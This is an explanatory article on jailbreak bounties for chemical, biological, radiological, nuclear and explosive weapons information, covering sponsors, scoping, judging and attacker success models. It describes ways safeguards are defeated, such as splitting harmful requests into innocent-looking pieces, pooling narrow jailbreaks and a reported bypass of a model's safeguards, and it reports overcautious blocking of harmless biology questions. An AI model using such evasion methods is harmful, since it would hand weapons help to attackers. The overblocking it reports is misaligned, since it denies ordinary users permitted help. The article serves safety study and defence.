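# Jailbreak bounties for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons information: how they are scoped and judged, and what they measure

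## What a weapons-information jailbreak bounty is

A weapons-information jailbreak bounty is a cash reward for getting an AI model to answer questions about weapons that its developer has tried to stop it from answering. The models are large language models, which power chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), and sometimes also explosive (CBRNE). AI companies offer most of these rewards, usually to outsiders they have vetted, though public contests have offered some too. The bounties are a form of red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does.

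Anthropic announced a bounty of this kind in August 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven of them in *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) and credited only Anthropic with paying for jailbreaks in high-risk domains. OpenAI opened its own bounty that same month, and by July 2026 both companies had ongoing programmes.

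### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they defeat

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a restaurant chain instructs its chatbot never to give away the house recipes. A customer who finds a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the barbecue sauce recipe has jailbroken it. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for the sauce, and universal if it works for nearly the whole recipe book, with quantities and cooking times. Most weapons bounties pay for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's August 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, counts a jailbreak as universal once it has drawn answers to a set number of harmful questions chosen in advance.

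Two mechanisms are meant to stop a customer from getting a weapons recipe from a model. The first is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model until it tends to turn down requests it should refuse. The second is a classifier, a separate AI system that reads prompts and replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful, whatever the main model has written. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic (2025), the system follows a list of principles that define which content to allow and which to block, and it covers a narrow range of harms.

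One layer of safeguards can hide the failure of another. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 in several configurations: with full production safeguards, with the biological classifiers switched off, and with neither classifiers nor trained refusals on biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while the variants with full safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Someone who attacked only the version with full safeguards would not have seen the problem. Bounty participants are generally in that position. They attack all the safeguards together, so the result seldom shows which layer was responsible.

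### Why jailbreaks fit badly into an ordinary bug bounty

The idea of paying outsiders comes from software security. In a bug bounty, a company publishes a list of its products and pays people who report security holes in them. In Meta's programme, which is typical, a report must identify a flaw that creates a security or privacy risk, and researchers must use test accounts rather than other people's. If two people report the same flaw, Meta pays the first. It sets the sum by impact, ease of exploitation and the quality of the report, with a minimum of $500. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025 across all its programmes, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. HotHardware's *Google Raises Top Android Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million* reports that Google's highest Android reward is now $1.5 million, for taking over the security chip of a Pixel phone without any action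 by the owner and keeping control of it.

Google did not extend this arrangement to jailbreaks when it began paying for flaws in its generative AI products. Its 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives the reasons, which anyone who does pay for jailbreaks has to work around.

The most basic problem with jailbreaks is that nobody can point to the part of a language model that released the prohibited information, whereas a programmer who learns of a hole in a login page can find the faulty code and rewrite it. Google warned that a given model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that closing them all may be infeasible. OpenAI has taken a similar view. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company as calling disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".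 Paying only the first reporter is also difficult, because two prompts can use the same trick with hardly a word in common, and Google found it hard to write rules for telling a duplicate from a new find.

Reports are also hard to verify because the same prompt, sent to the same model under the same settings, may produce a forbidden answer once and a refusal the next time. When a report fails to reproduce, Google's staff cannot tell whether the reporter was wrong, they made a mistake themselves, or the behaviour appears only once in a hundred tries. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty sets a threshold for one related flaw, hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent, by requiring the attack to work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The forum post objects that this bar is far too high, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. That is a fair point about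 a single damaging answer, but a weapons project would need many correct answers, and if a jailbreak works only one time in a hundred, the company could also detect it during the many failed attempts.

Success is also a matter of degree, unlike with a stolen password, which either opens the account or doesn't. The restaurant's chatbot might list the ingredients without the quantities, give quantities that would ruin the sauce, or offer a generic barbecue recipe found in any cookbook. It is unclear whether such replies count as leaks, and sponsors mostly handle them with partial payment. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and uses an internal scoring rubric to measure how detailed and accurate the replies are. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion.

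To show that a model will reveal dangerous knowledge, a participant has to make it produce the text that the sponsor wants nobody to have. A software exploit stops working once the flaw is patched, but correct instructions for a weapon stay correct after the developer has fixed the model. Philosophers and security researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known, and it is why these programmes are secretive. Google tells people who report ordinary flaws in its products that "we buy bugs, not silence", but Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, including those it has already fixed.

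One of Google's reasons for not paying for jailbreaks is that they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. That is a good reason to exclude jailbreaks that make a chatbot swear, but it doesn't hold when the user wants a weapon, because other people are at risk. This partly explains why OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty but runs private campaigns that pay for them where the harm is biological.

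### The main programmes

Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, and gave participants access to a safeguard system the company had not yet deployed. In February 2025 it held a public demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers, with prizes. One contestant, who had come to red-teaming from psychology and biology, won $23,000, according to Yanni in *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*. Another invite-only round followed in May 2025, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it closed, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. The company's continuing programme runs through HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other companies, and its current terms date from March 2026. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers.

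OpenAI has run its bounties one model at a time. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used the same ten-question format for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set only five questions, all on biology, and covered only GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop application. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme and doubled the reward.

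Learn Prompting also ran a CBRNE track in 2025 as part of its HackAPrompt 2.0 contest, which had OpenAI as a sponsor. Entrants needed no experience, and the organisers paid for successful jailbreaks and gave prizes for the shortest, funniest and strangest prompts. Amazon started a private bounty for its Nova models in November 2025, with CBRN among several subjects. The reward in the table is the maximum for the whole programme, and Amazon gives no separate figure for weapons.

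| Sponsor | Date | Model or system | Subject | Top reward | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Safeguard system not yet deployed | CBRN, cybersecurity | $15,000 | Invited applicants |
| Anthropic (public demonstration) | February 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers | Chemical weapons | One entrant won $23,000 | The public |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with new classifiers | CBRN | $25,000 | Earlier participants and invited applicants |
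| Learn Prompting (HackAPrompt 2.0) | 2025 | Not named in the announcement | CBRNE | Share of a $50,000 pool | Anyone |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology, chemistry | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invitees |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology, chemistry | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invitees |
| Amazon | November 2025 | Nova models | CBRN among others | $25,000 | Invited researchers and academic teams |
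| Anthropic (continuing) | Terms of March 2026 | Latest Claude model and its classifiers | Biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Biology | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted applicants and invitees |
| OpenAI (continuing) | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward | Biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

The top reward has more than tripled in two years, while the two leading sponsors have both narrowed their bounties to biology. Anthropic's previously covered CBRN and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's covered biology and chemistry. Rewards may have risen because the safeguards have become harder to beat, but companies might equally pay more because a stronger model makes each failure more dangerous. OpenAI gave no reason for doubling its reward. These figures are maximum rewards and don't indicate how much anyone has received.

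Weapons bounties pay mid-range rewards compared with the rest of the market. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the price list for a bounty on generative AI flaws in general, offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology, and Google's top Android reward is $1.5 million.

The table also mixes tests of unreleased safeguards with tests of live systems. Anthropic's bounties of August 2024 and May 2025 tested safeguards the company had not yet released, so a successful attack could still lead to changes before customers had the product. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were already in use when OpenAI invited people to attack them, and the two continuing programmes also cover live systems. A successful report on a live system means that the vulnerability was open to the public for some time before anyone was paid to look for it.

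Several large developers have no such bounty. Google still handles these jailbreaks outside its reward programme for AI flaws. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), which announced the programme, directed concerns about content to the feedback button inside each product, which records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need. Google had said in 2024 that it planned grants for jailbreak research, but these were for selected researchers and not an open reward. xAI, in a security notice valid until June 2026, gave a safety team's email address for jailbreaks and reserved its paid programme for product security.

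The evidence on Meta conflicts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) lists among the company's progress that its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". But in its April 2026 terms, Meta invited reports on its language models that demonstrated privacy or security issues, such as the extraction of training data, and did not mention weapons. Meta may have broadened its terms between April and July, or it may run a private program. Its public terms from April do not justify adding it to the table.

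OpenAI's terms of July 2026 appear to be the most recent that any of these sponsors has published. From 28 July, only GPT-5.6 was in scope, and OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about later changes. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship since November, is now in scope.

### What every sponsor has to decide

The sponsor of such a bounty has to decide which information is off limits, what counts as a win, who judges the replies, and who may know the questions, the winning prompts and the results. Biology includes school textbook material as well as weapons programmes, so the sponsor has to specify which parts are off limits. A win could require one answer or ten, from a single prompt or several. The judge has to know enough to tell a real answer from a confident wrong one. These decisions constrain one another. A sponsor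 that keeps its questions secret has to vet everyone who sees them, and the fewer people see them, the fewer can check whether the judge was right.

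## Which information is off limits

A sponsor sets the scope of a weapons bounty at three levels. It names a broad category, such as CBRN or biology, lists what the model may and may not discuss within it, and picks a few questions to represent everything forbidden. For the restaurant chatbot, the category would be the house recipes. The list might let the chatbot name allergens but not quantities, and the questions might cover ten dishes whose recipes a contestant has to extract.

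The public can usually find out that a bounty covers a category such as biology, but not which parts of that category it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI show their questions only to people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has published lists from its research, but its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) leaves out which threats the company prioritizes, to avoid making attempts more likely.

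### From a written list to a blocked reply

Anthropic calls its list a constitution, a word it also uses for a separate document on how Claude should behave in general. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a version for chemical weapons. The permitted examples include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

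Anthropic's researchers use this list to make training examples for the classifier, which doesn't consult the list when it reads a chat. They have an unguarded model write questions about both permitted and forbidden entries, then answer them. They make more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and the classifier learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden information from the full set. A classifier trained only on weapons chemistry might treat any chemistry as a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted entries essential for keeping the system from refusing too much.

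Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so it does not fit a list that only separates allowed from prohibited information. By May 2025 Anthropic was sorting uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and a middle group that could be permissible but is also relevant to the threats that concern it. The same dual-use question can be off limits for one Claude model and allowed for another. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passes dual-use requests to Opus 5, which has less biological ability.

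Anthropic aims to stop its models from giving extended help with a whole weapons project, beyond what someone could manage without a language model. It does not aim to stop people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent, though its safeguards often block these too. The experts it consulted had stressed that weapons projects are long and prone to failure. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company acknowledges that this assumption leaves its protection weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

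### What the questions stand for

Contestants pass or fail on a set of questions that covers only a small sample of the forbidden information, so the size of the set affects how much a win proves. Suppose a technique works on 80% of forbidden questions and the sponsor draws its questions at random. The technique would succeed on all ten questions in a set about 11% of the time, but on all five in a smaller set about 33% of the time. When OpenAI cut its set from ten questions to five, it made it easier for a jailbreak that fails on some questions to pass as universal, unless the five are harder or better chosen than the ten were, which outsiders can't check.

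Anthropic says one limit of its evidence is that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so a real attacker who needed answers to the easier questions would face weaker protection than the contest results suggest.

### How laws and risk frameworks draw the category

The CBRN label comes from military and emergency planning, where the four hazards require similar protective suits and detectors. They have less in common as subjects for a chatbot, and the organisations that regulate, test or build AI group them differently.

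MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has one of the widest definitions. Its hazard taxonomy includes a class called indiscriminate weapons, which covers CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. The taxonomy is for testing ordinary chatbots, so a reply fails if it helps with or encourages making such a weapon, regardless of how many people the weapon could kill.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers CBRN attacks and accidents but not explosives. Developers who sign its safety chapter must consider whether a model lowers the barriers to CBRN weapons or increases the damage they could do.

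California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, treats help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is expert-level and the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also excludes information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that recites an encyclopedia article on nerve agents would fail the MLCommons test if the article helped someone make a nerve agent, but would not create a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

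OpenAI and Anthropic have narrowed their risk frameworks to focus on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical capabilities together and leaves nuclear and radiological ones for further research. OpenAI's first bounties, three months later, had the same scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In 2025 the equivalent of the lower threshold still covered radiological and nuclear weapons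 too. Anthropic deals with legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents, so the narrower thresholds don't show that it ignores nuclear weapons.

| Document or programme | Weapons covered | Explosives |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons hazard taxonomy | CBRN and high-yield explosives | Yes |
| HackAPrompt 2.0 contest (2025) | CBRNE | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN | No |
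| California's SB 53 (2025) | CBRN | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Chemical and biological | No |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's continuing bounties | Biological | No |

Lists of off-limits information include explosives when the aim is to see whether a chatbot misbehaves, and omit them when the aim is to prevent catastrophe. The Californian law may omit them because bomb-making information has circulated for decades and a chatbot adds little to it, though the law does not give a reason. Low death tolls are a less likely explanation, since the truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times the law's threshold. A company can leave explosives out of a bounty and still prohibit them. Anthropic's usage policy bans the development of high-yield explosives alongside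 CBRN weapons, and Anthropic (2026) reports on conventional weapons development as an area of misuse separate from biology.

### The narrowing to biology

Anthropic focused on chemical weapons before it focused on biological ones. The bounty that began in August 2024 had ten questions on CBRN. Sharma and colleagues then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons, partly to show that they could adapt the method to a different threat this way. The public demonstration of February 2025 used classifiers trained against chemical weapons queries, and all eight of its questions were about chemical weapons. Its result is therefore not evidence about biological weapons, although HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the classifiers as blocking CBRN content.

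Anthropic narrowed its bounty from CBRN topics to biology in May 2025. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) first asked for jailbreaks on "CBRN-related topics". In an update on 22 May, the day it moved participants to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic invited reports of jailbreaks found on public forums and defined the uses of concern as those related to biological threats. Anthropic said that the classifiers on Opus 4 also covered only biological weapons at first, and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. By March 2026 the terms of the continuing bounty referred only to "harmful biological questions". Since the bounty exists to test the classifiers, its scope probably narrowed because theirs did.

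Anthropic said in 2025 that it put biology first because it believed biological weapons accounted for the vast majority of the risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that a virus could spread far beyond its first target, while other weapons have more local effects, and that materials and equipment for biology have become cheaper and easier to get. When materials were scarce, a person with good instructions still could not do much with them. As materials become easier to obtain, more of the remaining barrier is knowledge, which language models supply. Anthropic's policy proposals have also shifted toward biology. A framework published in June by Anthropic (2026) lists biological weapons, rather than CBRN weapons, among its four categories of catastrophic risk.

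OpenAI has given no reason for dropping chemistry. Chemistry may always have been secondary, since the company called its 2025 programmes "bio" bug bounties and described their subject as "biorisks", even though the ten questions covered both biology and chemistry. OpenAI may also have decided that chemical answers would help an attacker less. Or it may have wanted questions that were easier to write and judge, since five on biology need fewer experts than ten across two sciences. Nothing in the announcements of April and July 2026 supports any of these inferences over the others.

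Models are still meant to refuse questions about nerve agents when a bounty covers only biology. Anthropic trains even its less protected models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. It also built a separate classifier for nuclear topics with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons because, it says, such information is hard for a private company to assess alone. But neither company's ongoing bounty rewards people for showing that the chemical or nuclear safeguards fail. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons other than those it has focused on, and it currently doesn't pay anyone to look for flaws in those areas.

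### Whether biology deserves to come first

The case for singling out one type of weapon depends on how severe the harm could be, how much of the knowledge is already public, and whether attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge or by something else.

A bounty on information can reasonably exclude nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive, but the main obstacle to building one is fissile material, which in practice only states can produce and a chatbot cannot supply. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material over an area, and the hard part is again getting the material. They would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon and leave an expensive clean-up. Knowledge of explosives is the most widely available of the five kinds, and attackers have used it often, so a model's answer adds the least to what they can already find.

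It is harder to decide whether chemical weapons information should be off limits. Chemical weapons have local effects, an attacker needs a lot of material to harm many people, governments control the trade in the most relevant ingredients, and much of the basic knowledge is old. Yet the best-known terrorist group to try both biological and chemical weapons succeeded with chemical ones. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with ample money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and caused no known deaths with them. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

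That history supports a focus on biology. If trained people with money failed at biology because they lacked know-how, a model that supplies it would matter more there than anywhere else, and a success could be much worse than the subway attack. But the history also suggests that someone with moderate skills is more likely to get a chemical weapon to work than a biological one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both include chemistry alongside biology, so leaving chemistry out of their bounties is harder to justify than leaving out nuclear weapons.

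More of the restricted information is already public in biology than in the other fields. Researchers publish their methods in journals, and university libraries hold much of what a classifier blocks. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, whereas a model might pick out the reliable sources and troubleshoot. This argument supports blocking sustained help, but it only weakly supports blocking individual facts. Researchers have to measure how much a model actually helps.

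### Cases on the boundary

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and they count as both biological and chemical. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers them however they are made. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers them as toxic chemicals and puts two, ricin and saxitoxin, in its most tightly controlled group. Organizers didn't have to classify toxins for a combined bio/chem bounty, but they do for one limited to biology. Anthropic's public terms don't mention toxins, though its biology safeguards on Fable 5 block toxicology, which suggests that it counts them as biological. If so, the category includes substances that the argument for it doesn't cover, because a toxin cannot reproduce or spread from one victim to the next.

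Anthrax should be easier to classify as biological, since it is a disease caused by a bacterium, but the notice for one jailbreak contest called it a chemical weapon. The mistake wouldn't affect prizes in a contest covering all of CBRNE, but in a contest limited to one category it would change whether an answer about anthrax was in scope. It also raises doubt about whether people who misclassify the agents can judge the answers.

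Illegal drugs are not weapons, although the chemistry overlaps. Sharma and colleagues say a universal jailbreak could make it possible to manufacture illegal substances at scale, and "restricted chemicals" in their sample list could describe drug ingredients as well as weapons ingredients. MLCommons classifies drug crimes as non-violent crimes, a separate category from indiscriminate weapons. A model should refuse to help run a drug laboratory, but a participant who gets it to help has not won a weapons bounty. Anthropic uses the Chemical Weapons Convention to draw the line for chemistry. Claude should help with college homework but not with making the chemicals in Schedule 1, the convention's strictest list.

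Harmless questions can also add up to a harmful one. A customer who asks the restaurant's chatbot how much salt goes into the barbecue sauce, then how long it simmers, then which vinegar the kitchen buys, can eventually piece together the recipe, though no single answer reveals it. A list that sorts topics one at a time cannot forbid the combination. Anthropic found that attackers could get past its first classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, partly because separate classifiers checked prompts and replies. It replaced them with one that reads each reply together with what the user asked, and in tests by human attackers this cut successful attempts by more than half. That helps when the pieces are in one conversation. Monitoring would have to catch someone who spreads the questions over several weeks or accounts, and each question might ask for a commonly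 available fact that the safeguards were never meant to block.

Vaccine research is the hardest case, because the legitimate work and the dangerous work can be the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic gives another example: captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Both weapons conventions judge such work by its purpose. The biological convention bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A classifier can judge purpose only from the text of the conversation, and a person with bad intentions can describe the work as vaccine research.

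OpenAI and Anthropic both make some restricted information available depending on who the user is. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic has a similar programme. The same fact can therefore be off limits to the public but available to a vaccine laboratory, so a list of forbidden topics for dual-use work also needs to specify who is allowed access.

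### How the line moved for Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology requests. Its tests had shown that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous requests from harmless ones precisely enough. The company said that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it launched with the broad block and narrowed it later.

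The safeguards affected legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task after a harmless request.

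On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower block. Over several weeks it had rewritten the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

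The August announcement applies the 85% figure to all biology-related switches across Anthropic's products, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published with the next model in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither gives the number of switches before or after, so the number of harmless requests the classifier still catches is unclear. Professional biologists may have noticed little change, since research questions stayed blocked in both versions. Fable 5.1 continued to redirect these questions, and Anthropic offered vetted scientists a version called Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research.

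Anthropic describes four zones: harmful content, dual-use content, a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, and clearly benign content. It deliberately blocks part of the safety margin because classifiers make mistakes, and one set exactly at the edge of the dangerous material would let some of it through. The August update shrank this margin and was meant to keep the harmful and dual-use zones blocked. This was possible because the retrained classifier was better at telling the zones apart. Anthropic had not come to regard more biology as safe.

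A narrow block can interfere much less with harmless use. Anthropic found that its improved classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries (one in 2,000) over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. That average covers everyone who used the model, including the many who never asked about biology, so the rate for microbiologists was presumably much higher.

The range of topics off limits for Fable 5 is also much broader than the range the bounty pays for. Someone who tricks the model into helping with an ordinary virology experiment has got past the classifier, but has not necessarily answered any of the questions that determine the reward.

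## Why most programmes pay for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks requests that the company blocks only as a precaution, or sometimes dual-use requests, but not the core harmful content. Tricking Fable 5 into helping with an ordinary virology experiment would probably count as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only specific behaviours within the harmful core, and Anthropic typically rates it low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic drew up these categories for cybersecurity, but its biology safeguards have similar zones.

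If the restaurant's chatbot refuses to discuss anything about the kitchen, getting it to name the oven's brand is a minor jailbreak, because only the recipes are secret.

### How much a universal jailbreak has to unblock

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and gets the model to give highly detailed, specific harmful information. Someone who has one can use the model in that domain almost as if it had no safeguards.

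Other sources define a universal jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up study, requires only that a technique work on a majority of the questions, while the terms of Anthropic's continuing bounty describe one that works regardless of the prompt. OpenAI's contests require success on every question on the list. A technique that worked on nine of OpenAI's ten questions could therefore meet Sharma and colleagues' definition and still not win the main prize.

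It can also be hard to tell whether a participant has one technique or several. In the public demonstration of February 2025, one contestant had to rework the prompt considerably for some questions and, for the last question, feed the model parts of the answer. Anthropic called this jailbreak borderline. Gray Swan, which runs jailbreak contests on many subjects, partly addresses this problem by requiring the model to generate most of the harmful information itself.

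The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks had commercial consequences in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

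If every model has narrow jailbreaks, a sponsor would learn little from paying for each one. Anthropic says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and a prize for universal jailbreaks tests whether it has succeeded.

### Why a novice would need one

Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker without scientific training who wants to carry out a long technical process. They set three conditions for a model to help such a person significantly. Its answers must be reliably accurate, because a non-expert usually can't check them. It must help with the vast majority of the person's questions. And its answers must be detailed and specific, because a beginner can't work out the next step from general knowledge.

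Suppose a novice baker wants to reproduce the restaurant's wedding cake, which takes ten steps, and asks the chatbot about each one. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all ten are right falls to about 0.1%. For someone who needs every answer, a technique that works on half the questions is therefore worth much less than half as much as one that works on all of them.

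Asking again helps most when the baker can tell a good answer from a bad one. With three tries at each step, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, so a baker who can recognise it has about a 0.99 chance of getting through all ten steps. A baker who can't might use the most common answer. At least two of the three answers will be right about 97% of the time, which gives a chance of roughly 0.75 over ten steps. This assumes the chatbot's mistakes are random. A model that has learned something wrong may well repeat it, in which case asking three times doesn't help.

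The baker could also find out by baking the cake, but that would take an afternoon and some eggs. In Anthropic's demonstration, an automatic grader told contestants whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, which takes far more time and effort.

Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to estimate how much partial protection helps. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. They base their attacker on their most successful participant, with a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one. This gives the attacker a 77% chance of completing each step. Over ten steps, the chance of success drops from about 60% with an unguarded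 model to about 7%. Over fifty steps, they estimate that it drops about 100,000-fold.

Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. It leaves out second attempts, though they concede that real non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions. If the attacker could recognise a failed step and had three independent tries at each, the chance of finishing ten steps would rise from 7% to 88%, and the 100,000-fold reduction over fifty steps would shrink to less than twofold. Most of the protection in this model therefore comes from the attacker's inability to notice and correct mistakes.

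A technique can also get past the safeguards every time and still produce wrong answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreak techniques. Its accuracy fell from 74% without a jailbreak to 49% with one technique and 32% with the other. Either technique would leave a novice with many wrong answers and no way to spot them.

Universal jailbreaks are also easier to pass on. A skilled person may need weeks to find one, but a novice can then copy it and reuse it for each new question. Someone with a collection of narrow jailbreaks has to find or adapt another for each new question. This is probably the best reason to pay for universal ones first, because it holds regardless of how many steps are involved or how well the attacker can check the answers.

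### Attackers who could manage with less

In February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Anthropic's researchers now track such gaps. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

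An attacker could also combine several narrow jailbreaks. In the public demonstration, two people got detailed answers to all eight questions with jailbreaks that Anthropic did not consider universal. They had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including classifiers that stayed the same all week and the automatic grader. On a live service, Anthropic could have noticed the repeated attempts, investigated the users and updated the classifiers.

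In Anthropic's earlier private bounty, no single report answered more than five of the ten questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. When Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports separately, the best total was still only six. But an attacker could collect jailbreaks from many people. At the lower standard of half the detail, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so someone with every report would have had a passing answer to all ten. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, so the pooled set might not have helped a novice much.

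Some attackers may need only one answer, in which case a narrow jailbreak is enough. If an attacker already knows how to do nine of ten steps, a single reply that is right with probability 0.9 gives a 0.9 chance of completing all ten. How easy a narrow jailbreak is to find depends on the question. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered, because a bounty otherwise provides little information about the step on which a real project is stuck.

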